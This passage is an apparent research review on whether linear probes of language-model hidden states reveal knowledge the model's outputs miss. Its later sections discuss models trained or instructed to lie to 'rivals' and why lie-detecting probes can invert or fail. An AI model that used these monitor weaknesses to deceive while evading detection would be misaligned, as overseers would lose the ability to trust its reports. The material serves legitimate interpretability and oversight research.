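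The probe's accuracy and the model's also seem to come from different sets of questions. Several of the probe's accuracies are 99.4%, which matches one mistake in 160 questions but is impossible with 80, where one mistake gives 98.75%. The probe's score therefore apparently covers the 80 original questions and their reversals, while the model's covers only the originals.

On such pairs, a probe could succeed by detecting whether the question names the two events in the same order as the story does. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the label is partly confounded with the question's format. Two other results in the paper also suggest this confound. In Qwen2.5 7B, a probe was 98.8% accurate on the commonsense stories by layer 4 of 28, which is very early for the result of causal reasoning to appear. Probes trained on one phrasing of the question averaged only 67% accuracy on four other phrasings,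 although a new probe trained for each phrasing was at least 95% accurate.

The controls don't remove this problem. For one control, Ding and Zhang gave each pair of events a random label and trained the probe on those labels. Accuracy fell to between 64% and 69%, but a question and its reversal share the same random label, so the control can't detect a probe that relies on the order of the events. Transfer to CounterBench, a benchmark with invented words, reached 84% to 91% at layer 24 and only 51% to 61% at layer 16. The layer 24 result rules out a probe that depends on familiar vocabulary, but a probe that relies on the order of the events could also transfer.

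A stricter test used six families of questions that separate direct causes from common causes and mere correlation. Ding and Zhang say they base their claim about the hidden states on this test rather than the first probe result. In Qwen2.5 14B and Mistral 7B, both the probe and the model were right on every question. The test therefore supports the claim that the hidden state contains the causal answer, but it provides no examples of a model failing to give that answer.

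### Removing and replacing the causal direction

Ding and Zhang also tested whether the model uses what they had found by removing from Qwen2.5 7B the main direction in which its hidden states for commonsense questions differ from those for their reversals. This reduced the difference in the model's output probabilities between 30 questions and their reversals by 96.3%. Removing a sham direction, found in the same way from nonsense stories, reduced it by 31.7%, and removing a random direction had almost no effect.

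The controls show that the choice of direction matters. However, the researchers removed the direction at layer 27, which they identify as the last block. Removing the main difference between two hidden states right before the output tends to make the outputs similar, whether or not that difference is causal. Moving the state along the direction, without removing the direction, had no detectable effect on accuracy.

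In another experiment, they took 42 questions that the model had answered wrongly and replaced the whole hidden state at the last token with one from a commonsense question that it had answered correctly. The model then answered 57.1% of them correctly, compared with 31.0% when the replacement came from a random question. At the last block, this amounts to transplanting the other question's answer. The success rate mostly measures how often the two questions had the same correct answer, and doesn't show whether the original state contained it.

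The best evidence for Ding and Zhang's account comes from the models' own answers. When they asked Qwen2.5 7B to choose between "c causes e" as option A and "e causes c" as option B, it was right at least 98.8% of the time, although it did badly when asked whether c causes e. The correct option was always A, so a preference for A could have helped. That preference can't fully explain the result, because the model was right less than 40% of the time when option A was "Yes, c causes e" and option B was "No". Swapping the options would show how much the preference contributed.

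### Leaving the probe less to do

As with addition, the comparison probe might be doing the task itself, by finding both sizes at the end of the prompt and subtracting one from the other. The training data may make this easier, because Yuchi and colleagues generated the pairs by number of digits, from two to nine. If both numbers in a pair have the same length, the leading digits decide which is larger, and the comparison doesn't require converting one notation into the other.

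Their best evidence against this is a second probe at the same token, a regression that predicts the logarithm of the ratio between the numbers. In four of the seven models, the comparison probe was much more reliable than this regression when the numbers were close. Yuchi and colleagues infer that those models carry out the comparison themselves. But the comparison probe is a logistic regression, which is influenced most by the close pairs because they are hardest to classify, while an ordinary regression is fitted to all ratios equally. This difference in training could favour the comparison probe even if both probes were subtracting. It doesn't explain why the advantage was large in only four models, so the inference may still be right for those.

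*Attention Deficits in Language Models* uses tasks that require no calculation. In the main task, the prompt assigns one word to KEY1 and another to KEY2, with hundreds of filler tokens after each, and asks for the value of KEY1. The filler repeats the wrong word 12 times. The probe reads only the last token's hidden state, so it can recover the right word only if the model's attention has brought it there. One passage describes training the probe only on failures, but the detailed protocol trains it on half of all the trials and scores it on the trials in the other half where the model chose a wrong word.

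On Qwen2.5 3B, the probe's accuracy on these errors rose from 1.9% at the embedding to 8.3% at layer 18 and 73.9% at the final layer. Guessing among the 50 or so candidate words would be right about 2% of the time. A stricter baseline is a probe that finds both assigned words and picks one at random, which would be right 50% of the time. The final-layer probe beats both baselines, which suggests that the hidden state does more than retain the words from the prompt.

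This was the best of four conditions. With twice as much filler, accuracy fell to 39.0%. A variant of the task gives one key three values in turn and asks for the first. Accuracy on it was 35.4% with the shorter filler and 12.4% with the longer, while picking one of the three values at random would give 33%. These figures still show that the right word often reaches the final state, but they don't show that anything there marks it as the answer.

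## Does a probe beat the model's own output scores?

A linear probe has a direction and a constant that sets its cut-off, and training fits both to the correct answers. A model's choice between two answers also depends on a direction and a cut-off, but nobody fits these to the task. A ground-truth probe can therefore beat the model just because its cut-off is better placed. So the main alternative to the hidden-knowledge explanation is that the model's output probabilities already contain what the probe finds, and only the rule for turning them into an answer is wrong.

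### Four questions and a misplaced cut-off

For example, a model might be asked four yes-or-no questions, two of which have "yes" as the correct answer. The margin is the model's logit for "yes" minus its logit for "no", and the model answers "yes" whenever the margin is above zero.

| Correct answer | Margin | Model's answer | Margin minus 2 | Answer after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 3.1 | yes | 1.1 | yes |
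| yes | 2.6 | yes | 0.6 | yes |
| no | 1.4 | yes | −0.6 | no |
| no | 0.9 | yes | −1.1 | no |

The model answers half the questions correctly, no better than guessing. But the two questions whose correct answer is "yes" have higher margins than the two whose correct answer is "no", so the margin's AUROC is 1. Moving the cut-off from 0 to 2 raises accuracy to 100%. A ground-truth probe that got all four right would appear to beat the model by 50 percentage points, even though it ranked the questions no better than the margin does.

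The margin is itself a linear reading of the hidden state. If h is the final hidden state after normalisation, and w_yes and w_no are the columns of the unembedding for the two answers, then

m = (w_yes − w_no)ᵀh

Comparing the probe's AUROC with the margin's tests whether the probe has a better direction, whereas a difference in accuracy could also come from the cut-off. A misplaced cut-off is most likely in models that nearly always give the same answer, as Llama 2 and Mistral did on the number comparisons.

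### Disagreements when one side is unsure

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) gave an early version of this explanation. It compared two ways of getting an answer from GPT2-XL and GPT-J. The first, querying, compares the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers. The second, probing, uses a logistic regression on the hidden state after a question and a candidate answer to classify the pair as correct or incorrect. Probing was more accurate for both models on all three datasets, by 0.7 to 20.6 percentage points.

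Liu and colleagues sorted the disagreements into three classes. In "confabulation", the query gives a wrong answer with high confidence and the probe has low confidence. In "heterogeneity", each method does better on a different subset of the questions. In "deception", both have high confidence, but the query is wrong and the probe is right. They took the term "deception" from earlier work and don't mean that the model intends to mislead.

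Only the last class is consistent with a model that has the answer but gives a different one. This class was rare on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions from web searches) and SciQ (science exam questions). It was common only on CREAK, a set of true and false factual claims, where the probe also made many errors. Liu and colleagues attribute the probes' advantage largely to better calibration, but they don't quantify its contribution. When a well-calibrated probe assigns answers a probability of 70%, about 70% of them are correct. The queries were poorly calibrated on BoolQ and CREAK.

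The cut-off for the models' queries may also have been misplaced. Both models' queries scored exactly 61.8% on BoolQ and about 50% on CREAK, as might happen if the models gave the same answer almost every time. Because the comparison uses accuracy and not ranking, it can't show how much a better cut-off would have improved accuracy.

The probes also had the advantage of being trained on labels. After Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on question-answer pairs, querying the fine-tuned model beat probing the original by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but trailed it by 1.7 on BoolQ.

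A weighted average of the query's and the probe's probabilities beat the probe alone in four of the six cases, so the output carries some information that the probe misses. Liu and colleagues infer that the model must encode this information non-linearly, but that doesn't follow, because the query uses the hidden state before the candidate answer and the probe uses the one after it.

### A model that always says yes

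Villuri, Shaik and Doboli's *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) measured the cut-off directly. They gave models the premises of a logical argument and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion follows, to be answered with one word, YES or NO. The 600 arguments come from 30 logical structures, each written for 20 topics. Every argument appears once with its true conclusion and once with a conclusion that differs in one respect, usually an added or missing negation. They tested each probe only on a structure left out of its training.

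Qwen3 0.6B answered YES all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A linear probe on its hidden states reached 89.8% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.964. However, the model's own margin (its YES score minus its NO score) had an AUROC of 0.887. The margins averaged 4.6 standard deviations above zero, and none was negative.

Villuri and colleagues then fitted only the cut-off on 29 structures and applied it to the thirtieth, which raised accuracy to 81.0%. Placing the cut-off at the median margin did just as well, and this requires knowing only that half the answers should be YES. The cut-off therefore accounts for 31 of the 39.8 points by which the probe beat the model's answers.

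Adding four worked examples to the prompt had almost the same effect. It moved the average margin to 0.01 standard deviations above zero and raised accuracy to 81.9%, while the AUROC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893. A similar shift may explain why extra examples removed some models' position bias on the number comparisons.

For five models, the researchers also varied the wording of the question and the names and order of the two answers. Across the 90 combinations with meaningful answer names, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. This is partly arithmetic, since a model whose margins are nearly all on one side must score about 50% on balanced questions. Within each model, the margin's AUROC varied two to eight times less than accuracy did. This is more informative because it shows that the prompt mostly changed the cut-off rather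 than the ranking.

Qwen3 4B was one exception. When it had to answer "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it didn't, its margin ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards in one option order, with an AUROC of 0.03, which changing the cut-off can't fix. Qwen3 8B had a different problem. Of its 1,200 free answers, 113 contained neither YES nor NO. Counting these as errors, its accuracy was 84.8%, compared with 94.3% when it had to choose between the two words.

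### What remains after the correction

On the logic task, the probe's AUROC exceeded the margin's by 0.076 for the 0.6B model, 0.010 for the 4B model and 0.008 for the 8B model. Villuri and colleagues call this advantage "real but thin". For the two larger models, the confidence intervals barely exclude zero.

Whether the probe's advantage looks small depends on the measure. AUROC is the share of pairs ranked correctly, so for the 0.6B model, the margin ranks 11.3% of pairs wrongly and the probe 3.6%. The probe therefore makes about two thirds fewer ranking errors than the margin. For the 4B model, the reduction is nearly half.

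The 4B model also provides cases that a misplaced cut-off can't explain. When the model had to choose between the two words, refitting its cut-off raised accuracy only from 92.3% to 92.7%, so the cut-off was already about right. The probe was right on 52 (63.4%) of the 82 conclusions that the model judged wrongly in its free answers. But the probe's overall accuracy was 95.0%, and it got only about 22 more conclusions right than the model did, so it must also have been wrong on about 30 that the model got right.

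Villuri and colleagues also compared the margin's direction, w_yes − w_no, with the probe's direction. In the 4B model, the two separate valid from invalid conclusions equally well. But the cosine between the margin's direction and the difference between the two classes' average hidden states rises only from 0.19 to 0.26 with model size, so the angle stays at about 75° or more. A ground-truth direction and an output direction can therefore differ by that much even when the output loses almost no information about validity.

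The remainder was larger in a second task, which asks whether an ant that follows a list of moves ends at a given position. For routes of two or three steps, the 0.6B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.587 and the probe 0.704, a difference of 0.118. For routes of four to six steps, the margin (0.538) and the probe (0.581) were both close to chance. The paper's range of 0.008 to 0.076 for the remainder covers only the logic task.

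### What the text gives away

A ground-truth probe reads hidden states that also carry information about the text itself, so some of its success may not depend on any judgment by the model. A control classifier trained only on the text, or on simple features of it, can help estimate how much.

For the logic task, word overlap between the premises and the conclusion gave an AUROC of 0.759, and a classifier on vectors from a separate, frozen text encoder gave 0.642. Both are far below the probe's 0.964, but the encoder may be too weak to show how well a classifier could do from the text alone. Villuri and colleagues also trained a probe on the model's hidden states for the conclusion alone, which reached 0.817. Without premises there is no argument to check, so this probe must have relied on how plausible the conclusion sounded.

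The score of the probe without premises depended heavily on how the conclusion was altered. It was 0.933 when the altered conclusion had an added negation, but 0.592 when it had the same words with their roles swapped. The probe with premises scored 0.915 on the role swaps, which are the best evidence that the model had compared the conclusion with the premises. In the ant task, every false position is the true endpoint of another route, and a probe without the route scored exactly 0.500.

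When models wrote their own conclusions, the probe appeared to work, but controls of this kind did better. For the 4B model, a classifier using ten features of the written answer, such as its length and completeness, beat the hidden-state probe by 12 to 13 points of AUROC. The models often failed by writing fragments, which are visible in the text. Before the model had written anything, four features of the problem's difficulty predicted success better than any hidden-state probe.

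### Scores that collapse onto one label

With three possible answers, correcting the cut-off takes two numbers. Yan, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, asked Qwen3.5 models to label statements as true, false or unknown given a set of facts and rules. To score a label, they added up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in a fixed answer string. On 1,000 problems with reworded rules, the 9B model's highest score went to "unknown" 999 times. In one of their examples, the correct label is "true":

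| | "true" | "unknown" | "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | −5.89 | −3.49 | −6.18 |
| Offset added | 3.25 | 0 | 1.55 |
| After the correction | −2.64 | −3.49 | −4.63 |

The same offsets apply to every problem. Yan and colleagues chose them without using any correct answers, by searching for values that made the three labels equally common on a separate set of problems. This search relied on knowing that each label was correct a third of the time, which they list as a limitation. The table gives accuracy on the reworded problems and the share of the probe's advantage that the offsets recover.

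| Model | String score | With offsets | Ground-truth probe | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 33.3% | 38.1% | 66.1% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 33.3% | 57.0% | 77.4% | 54% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 33.3% | 60.2% | 83.0% | 54% |

Assigning the labels at random in equal numbers would have left accuracy at 33%, so the larger models' scores must have distinguished between problems with different answers. Fitting the offsets on only 25 unlabelled problems worked nearly as well. The correction also helped OLMo 2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B on ProofWriter, a set of similar problems in more natural language. It did not help Pythia 12B, whose accuracy went from 34.3% to 33.5%.

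The collapse comes largely from how the researchers scored the answers. When a model writes its answer, the first token of the label determines which answer it gives. Scored on that token alone, the 9B model was right 56.8% of the time without any correction. Its accuracy fell to 33.3% only when the score included the rest of the string, which contains a closing tag. The gap of nearly 50 points between the probe and the string score therefore overstates the probe's advantage over the answers the model would write.

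A gap of about 23 points remains between the 9B probe and the corrected scores. Yan and colleagues suggest that it comes from distortions that vary from problem to problem, which a global offset can't remove. That is plausible, but misplaced cut-offs could still explain some of it. The label logits at the position the probe reads scored 57.4%, and misplaced cut-offs may have lowered that figure too, since it measures accuracy rather than ranking.

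The probe had to do more than recognise words. A bag-of-words classifier, which uses only the words that occur in a problem, reached 64.0% accuracy on problems like those in training and 38.1% on the reworded ones. In a separate check, probes trained on random labels stayed near chance, at 30% to 34%.

### Ranking the answers to one question

The best evidence against the cut-off explanation comes from *Inside-Out*, which defines knowledge so that the cut-off has no effect. For a question q, let S be any rule that uses the model to score candidate answers. The model's knowledge of the answer according to S is the share of pairs in which a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one:

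K(q) = (correct–wrong pairs with S(correct) > S(wrong)) / (all correct–wrong pairs)

Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the order of the answers, so it doesn't change K. A model has hidden knowledge if some score based on its hidden states gives a higher average K than every score based on its output probabilities, by a statistically significant margin.

In one example from the study, Gemma 2 9B is asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its code with a BMW engine. The candidates include two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The probability that the model generates an answer is higher for the correct one in three of the eight pairs. P(True), the probability that the model outputs "True" when asked whether a given answer is correct, is higher for the correct one in five.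 A linear probe on the model's hidden states scores the correct answer higher in all eight.

The full study covers about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the model, had a second language model judge them, and added the true answer if it was missing. The probe's training questions shared no people, companies or works with the test questions. The probe had the highest K for all three models on all four types of question. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best output score, usually P(True), and the gain ranged from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma. In a smaller test on Qwen3 32B, the gain was 12.5%.

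In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 samples. Chance can't explain this. The study's counts imply that the models gave more than 200 different answers to a typical question about a spouse, so a random ranking would put the true answer first less than once in 200 questions.

These results rule out a shared cut-off, but not every correction that uses output alone. Some names are more probable than others whatever the question, because they are common or short. Yan and colleagues' offsets differ by label, so they can change which answer ranks first for a given problem. With names as answers, the equivalent would be to subtract each name's log-probability without the question from its log-probability with the question. *Inside-Out* corrects for length but does not include this score in its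 main comparison.

The definition also covers every possible output score, but the study tests only three, none of them trained, while the probe was trained on 2,000 labelled answers. It would be fairer to compare the probe with a classifier trained on the same labels, with the three output scores as its inputs.

The probe may also have partly learned to recognise clean, standard names. Its correct training examples were the model's most probable answers, while the wrong ones were sampled at a high temperature, which makes unusual text more likely. Recognising standard names would help the probe pick out the true answer, which comes from a database, from among hundreds of samples.

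The advantage is also much smaller when the goal is to choose one answer. The researchers used each score to select the highest-scoring answer among the 1,000 samples. Averaged over the three models, the probe's choice was right 23.7% of the time, compared with 22.3% for the probability of the answer. For Gemma, where the probe's advantage in K was largest, the rates were 23.7% and 23.2%. K counts every pair equally, so a score can raise K a lot by correctly ordering answers that would never rank first. The probe's average rises to 32.0% when the true answer is added to the samples, so a larger share of its advantage involves answers that the models almost never write.

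### A gap that appears on one dataset

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, compared P(True) with a simple classifier on the hidden state, using four datasets. The classifier projects the hidden state onto a few directions chosen using the labels, then checks whether it lies closer to the average for correct answers or the average for wrong ones. Like a linear probe, it separates the two classes with a flat boundary, and the two methods performed almost equally well. The table shows AUROC for Qwen2 7B.

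| Dataset | P(True) | Hidden-state reading |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.477 | 0.929 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.952 | 0.967 |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 0.931 | 0.963 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.925 | 0.914 |

On three of the datasets, asking the model whether an answer is correct works about as well as a trained reading of its hidden states. On TruthfulQA, P(True) ranks no better than chance, so no cut-off could rescue it. (Another comparison in the paper gives P(True) an AUROC of 0.64 for the same model and dataset, which would still leave a gap of about 0.3.)

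Cho and colleagues argue that models output TruthfulQA's misconceptions with confidence even though their hidden states still contain information that these answers are wrong. But Namjoo and colleagues found that the wording of the answers, especially negation, also indicates which ones are true.

The paper's checks don't remove that doubt. A probe given only the answer's length scored 0.54, but length is only one cue. Probes also did well on paraphrases they hadn't seen, with an AUROC of 0.926, but paraphrasing a negated answer usually leaves it negated, so the probes could still have relied on negation. Across eight models, probes trained on TruthfulQA alone averaged between 0.39 and 0.66 on the other three datasets. We would expect this if the probes had learned cues specific to TruthfulQA, though Cho and colleagues attribute it to correctness lying along a different direction in each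 dataset. Training on several datasets together raised the average to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the instruction-tuned models.

A steering experiment gives some evidence that the model uses the probe's direction. Pushing Qwen2 7B's hidden states along this direction lowered the model's error rate on TruthfulQA from 56% to 52%, and pushing them the other way raised it to 61%. Random directions changed it by less than one percentage point. However, a direction that makes the model more inclined to deny things could have the same effect on this dataset.

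### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they rank different things. Villuri and colleagues use a single yes-or-no margin to rank conclusions from different arguments against each other, the setting where a shared cut-off can distort the results most. *Inside-Out* ranks different answers to the same question, so a shared cut-off cannot affect its results. Villuri and colleagues claim that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. Their evidence supports this for yes-or-no checks on short arguments, but it does not extend to *Inside-Out*, which had already compared its probe with output scores by ranking.

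The room for improvement also differs. K can't exceed 1, so a probe can have a relative advantage of 40% only if the best output score ranks no more than 71% of pairs correctly. On the logic task, the margin's AUROC was between 0.887 and 0.980, so a probe's relative advantage could be at most 13%. The next table puts the AUROC results on one scale by showing the share of the output score's ranking errors that the probe removes.

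| Study and task | Output score | Probe or reading | Ranking errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villuri and colleagues, logic, 0.6B | 0.887 | 0.964 | 68% |
| Same, 4B | 0.979 | 0.989 | 48% |
| Same, 8B | 0.980 | 0.989 | 45% |
| Same, short ant routes, 0.6B | 0.587 | 0.704 | 28% |
| Same, long ant routes, 0.6B | 0.538 | 0.581 | 9% |
| Cho and colleagues, SciQ | 0.952 | 0.967 | 31% |
| Same, FEVER | 0.931 | 0.963 | 46% |
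| Same, CommonsenseQA | 0.925 | 0.914 | none |
| Same, TruthfulQA | 0.477 | 0.929 | 86% |

On this scale, the two papers' results look less contradictory. When the model can do the task at all, a probe trained on its hidden states usually makes between a quarter and two thirds fewer ranking errors than its output scores. The figures for the 4B and 8B models are very uncertain because they come from differences of about 0.01. TruthfulQA is still the outlier, and it is also the dataset with known cues in its text.

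The studies also differ in which alternatives they rule out. A control task here means training the same probe on random labels to see how much it can learn by memorising.

| Study | Output comparison | Text controls | Missing from the main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | accuracy and calibration of queries | none | text-only encoder, ranking by output margin, control task |
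| Villuri and colleagues | ranking by margin, fitted cut-off | word overlap, frozen encoder, ten answer features | control task (they use permutation tests) |
| Yan and colleagues | string scores with offsets, label logits | bag of words | text-only encoder, ranking by output margin |
| *Inside-Out* | ranking by three output scores | no shared names between training and test | text-only encoder, trained output score, control task |
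| Cho and colleagues | ranking by P(True) | length, paraphrases | text-only encoder, control task |

The lack of a text-only encoder matters most for TruthfulQA, where an encoder that reads only the question and the answer might score nearly as well as the probe. It matters less for *Inside-Out*, because a text encoder is unlikely to know who an obscure author's spouse is, although it could still recognise a well-formed name. *Inside-Out* is weakened more by the lack of a trained output score. Villuri and colleagues' permutation tests show that their probe's score is not due to chance, and memorisation is a poor explanation for it because they held out whole logical structures. The lack of a control task therefore weakens their study less than it weakens the others.

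## When the truth and the model's answer coincide in the training data

A probe that detects lies would be most useful on a model that nobody has caught lying. Its developers would have to train the probe on questions whose answers they could check, and the model may have answered all of those truthfully. The correct answers and the model's answers would then give identical labels, so the developers couldn't tell from the training data whether the probe detects the truth or the answer the model is about to give.

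### Two features that agree until the test

Suppose a hidden state has only two entries, t for the truth and a for the model's answer, each +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". The model is truthful throughout the training data, so only the states (1, 1) and (−1, −1) occur. In the test data it always lies, which gives (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

| Probe | Weights | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the test |
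|---|---|---|---|
| reads the truth | (1, 0) | 100% | 100% |
| reads the answer | (0, 1) | 100% | 0% |

Held-out examples from the training situation can't distinguish the probes, because both score 100% there too. Adding more examples wouldn't help, since they would only repeat the same two states, in which the truth and the model's answer coincide.

Training still has to produce some set of weights, and in this example the sizes of the two features determine the result. Make the answer feature twice as large, so that h = (t, 2a). A logistic regression with a penalty on large weights then learns weights proportional to (1, 2), the direction in which the two training states differ. In the test a = −t, so the probe's score is proportional to

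t + 4a = −3t

This always has the wrong sign, so accuracy is 0%. If the truth feature were the larger one, the same training on the same labels would give 100% accuracy.

A probe that scores 0% still separates true from false, since reversing its readings would make every one correct. The same holds for AUROC. When the model's answer is always the opposite of the truth, a probe with an AUROC of 0.1 for the truth has an AUROC of 0.9 for the model's answer. A score far below chance is therefore poor evidence that a model has hidden or erased what it knows.

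### Telling the truth to an ally and lying to a rival

Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between labels "perfect aliasing" and studies it with a game. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, and the prompt assigns new letters to 0 and 1 on every trial, so a probe can't succeed by learning which letter comes next.

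Some models learned the game through reinforcement learning, which rewarded truthful answers to allies and false answers to rivals. Others were only instructed to deceive rivals. The probes are logistic regressions on the last token of the prompt. One kind is trained only on ally trials, where the truth and the prescribed answer are the same, and the other is trained on both ally and rival trials. The table shows how well each kind ranks the true bit on held-out rival trials, using the final layer.

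| Model | False answers to rivals | AUROC, ally-only probe | AUROC, mixed probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, rewarded (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, rewarded | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, instructed | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rewarded, constant answer to rivals | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
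| Mistral 7B, rewarded, constant answer to rivals | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The mixed probe recovers the bit perfectly from the first five models' hidden states when they lie, whereas someone who had only the ally-only probe might conclude that the models no longer represented it. The mixed probe also had about twice as many training examples (700 instead of roughly 350), and Jayabahu didn't run a comparison with equal numbers, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from separating the labels.

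The last two models give every rival the same value, whatever the bit is, so about half of those answers are false. Their ally-only probes don't invert, as one would expect if the inverted probes in the other rows follow the answer the model is about to give. An answer that never varies can't reverse the ranking, so the order depends on whatever the probe has picked up about the truth. But these two models never learned to give rivals the opposite of the truth, so they may not represent the prescribed answer at all. Jayabahu doesn't directly compare the prescribed answer with the model's own on trials where the two differ.

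### Where in the network the probe inverts

In the rewarded Gemma model, the ally-only probe still ranked the rival trials correctly at layer 16. In the first of the three runs, its AUROC was 0.354 at layer 26, 0.008 at layer 27 and zero from layer 29 to the last layer, 42. The mixed probe was perfect from layer 4 onward. The two-feature example suggests that the ally-only probe switches to the model's answer at the depth where that answer becomes the larger of the two features. This would happen in later layers because a model about to give an answer probably represents it more strongly in layers closer to the output.

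The directions of the ally-only and mixed probes also become less similar in deeper layers. In four rewarded models, the cosine between them was above 0.91 at layers 4 and 8, but between 0.53 and 0.59 at the final layer. If the mixed probe were simply the ally-only probe with its sign reversed, the cosine would be −1. The high cosines in early layers show that probes trained on these two sets of examples can end up almost parallel. Noise is therefore a less likely explanation for the lower cosines here than for the near-perpendicular probes in the counting and multiple-choice experiments, though the probes could be noisier in deep layers.

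An inverted probe might only be reading the next output token. Jayabahu tested this in a version of the game without letters, where the model answers with the digit itself. Jayabahu took the unembedding direction that distinguishes the two digits, removed it from the hidden states and retrained the ally-only probe. The AUROC stayed at 0.000 in the rewarded Gemma model and went from 0.998 to 0.997 in the instructed Llama model, so the inversion doesn't depend on that one direction. It could still depend on the answer, because the hidden states may also represent the answer along other directions. Jayabahu therefore calls the test a limited control.

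In the instructed Gemma model, steering the hidden state at layer 32 along the ally-only direction varied the share of truthful answers to rivals between 16% and 93% when the bit was 1. Steering along the mixed direction unexpectedly varied it only between 37% and 52%, even though that direction predicts the truth far better at that layer. When the bit was 0, steering along the mixed direction never produced a truthful answer. Steering may therefore have biased the model towards one of the two values without affecting anything it uses as the truth.

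### Frozen and refitted probes

Researchers who compare a model under several prompts must choose between training a new probe for each prompt and applying one frozen probe to all of them. Jayabahu tried both on Llama 3.1 8B with 15 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. He kept the model's weights the same throughout and trained every probe only on ally trials.

| | New probe for each wording | One frozen probe |
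|---|---|---|
| Range of AUROC on rival trials | 0.080 to 1.000 | 0.875 to 1.000 |
| Median difference between wordings with similar deception rates | 0.335 | 0.025 |
| AUROC on the wording with the largest gap | 0.080 | 0.986 |

On the wording in the last row, both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly. The frozen probe still detects the truth along the same direction as before, so this wording did not reverse the model's representation of the truth, even though the new probe's score alone would suggest that it did. With roughly 350 training examples and 4,096 dimensions, many directions separate the ally trials perfectly, and changing the wording can change which one training selects.

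A frozen probe can also mislead, because a low score can mean just that the information has moved to another direction. Jayabahu applied a mixed probe from the game with a stated bit to a task in which the rewarded Gemma model had to work the bit out. The frozen probe's AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while a probe trained on the new task reached 1.000 by layer 24. A new probe tests whether the information is still decodable, provided that its training labels separate the truth from the model's answer.

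### A bit the model has to work out

In the main game, the mixed probe may only be reading a copy of the bit from the prompt. Jayabahu calls this the most important limitation of the positive result. Developers who monitor a model for lies usually face a harder case, where the truth isn't stated in the text and the model has to infer it. Jayabahu acknowledges that reading a stated fact doesn't solve that problem.

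A second task comes closer. Each prompt gives the lengths of two queues, P and Q, and a rule such as "the bit is 1 if P holds fewer items than Q." Other prompts use "more" instead of "fewer". Finding the bit requires knowing both which queue is longer and whether the rule uses "fewer" or "more". Neither fact alone nor any weighted sum of the two predicts the bit, because reversing one fact always reverses what the other implies.

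This guards against a probe that does the task itself better than the addition experiments did, because a linear probe can add two numbers but can't combine these two facts. In an instructed Gemma model, both facts were perfectly decodable at layers 8 and 16, while the mixed probe for the bit was still at chance. The mixed probe reached 1.000 at layer 24, so the model had apparently combined the facts by then. A probe trained on two of the task's four templates and then frozen had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98 on the other two from layer 28.

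The truth can coincide with features of the question as easily as with the model's answer. Jayabahu trained a probe only on prompts with "more". It succeeded on those prompts by layer 8, but on prompts with "fewer" its AUROC dropped to exactly zero at layers 16 and 20. When the training prompts all use one rule, "the first queue is longer" and "the bit is 1" are the same label, so the probe had learned to compare the queues.

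None of the models lied reliably on this task. The instructed Gemma model deceived rivals 54.5% of the time and gave allies the right answer only 73.3% of the time. Three attempts to teach the behaviour through rewards failed. The paper therefore has no example of a model that lies consistently while its hidden states contain a truth it had to infer.

### Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, had already separated the truth from the model's output on purpose. They fine-tuned eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, for a total of 96 fine-tuned models. Each one answers correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and follows a faulty rule when it contains the name Bob. For addition, the faulty rule accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.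 For questions about whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, the rule gives the answer yes if the city lies east of Greenwich.

A probe trained on Alice's prompts could learn the correct answer or whatever the model is going to output, and Mallen and colleagues point out that the training data don't distinguish the two. They tested it on Bob's prompts and measured the share of a performance gap that it recovers:

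share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the score of a probe trained and tested on Alice's prompts. The floor is the score of a probe trained on Bob's prompts to predict his answers, when it is used to predict the correct answers instead. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between the two by giving the probe two hidden states per question, one after each possible answer. An ordinary logistic regression on the hidden state at the end of the prompt recovered 81%.

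In a harder test, the probe was trained on Alice's easiest questions and classified Bob's hardest. The best method reached an AUROC of 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap between the floor of 0.53 and the ceiling of 0.87. This test is closer to the situation of a developer who can check only easy answers.

These probes mostly tracked the truth, while Jayabahu's ally-only probes inverted at the final layer. Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of layer. Mallen and colleagues also found that probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output, so they chose an earlier one. They took the earliest layer whose AUROC on Alice's prompts exceeded 0.5 by at least 95% as much as the best layer's did. This method needs no examples from Bob, but it assumes that the truth becomes readable at an earlier layer than the model's answer.

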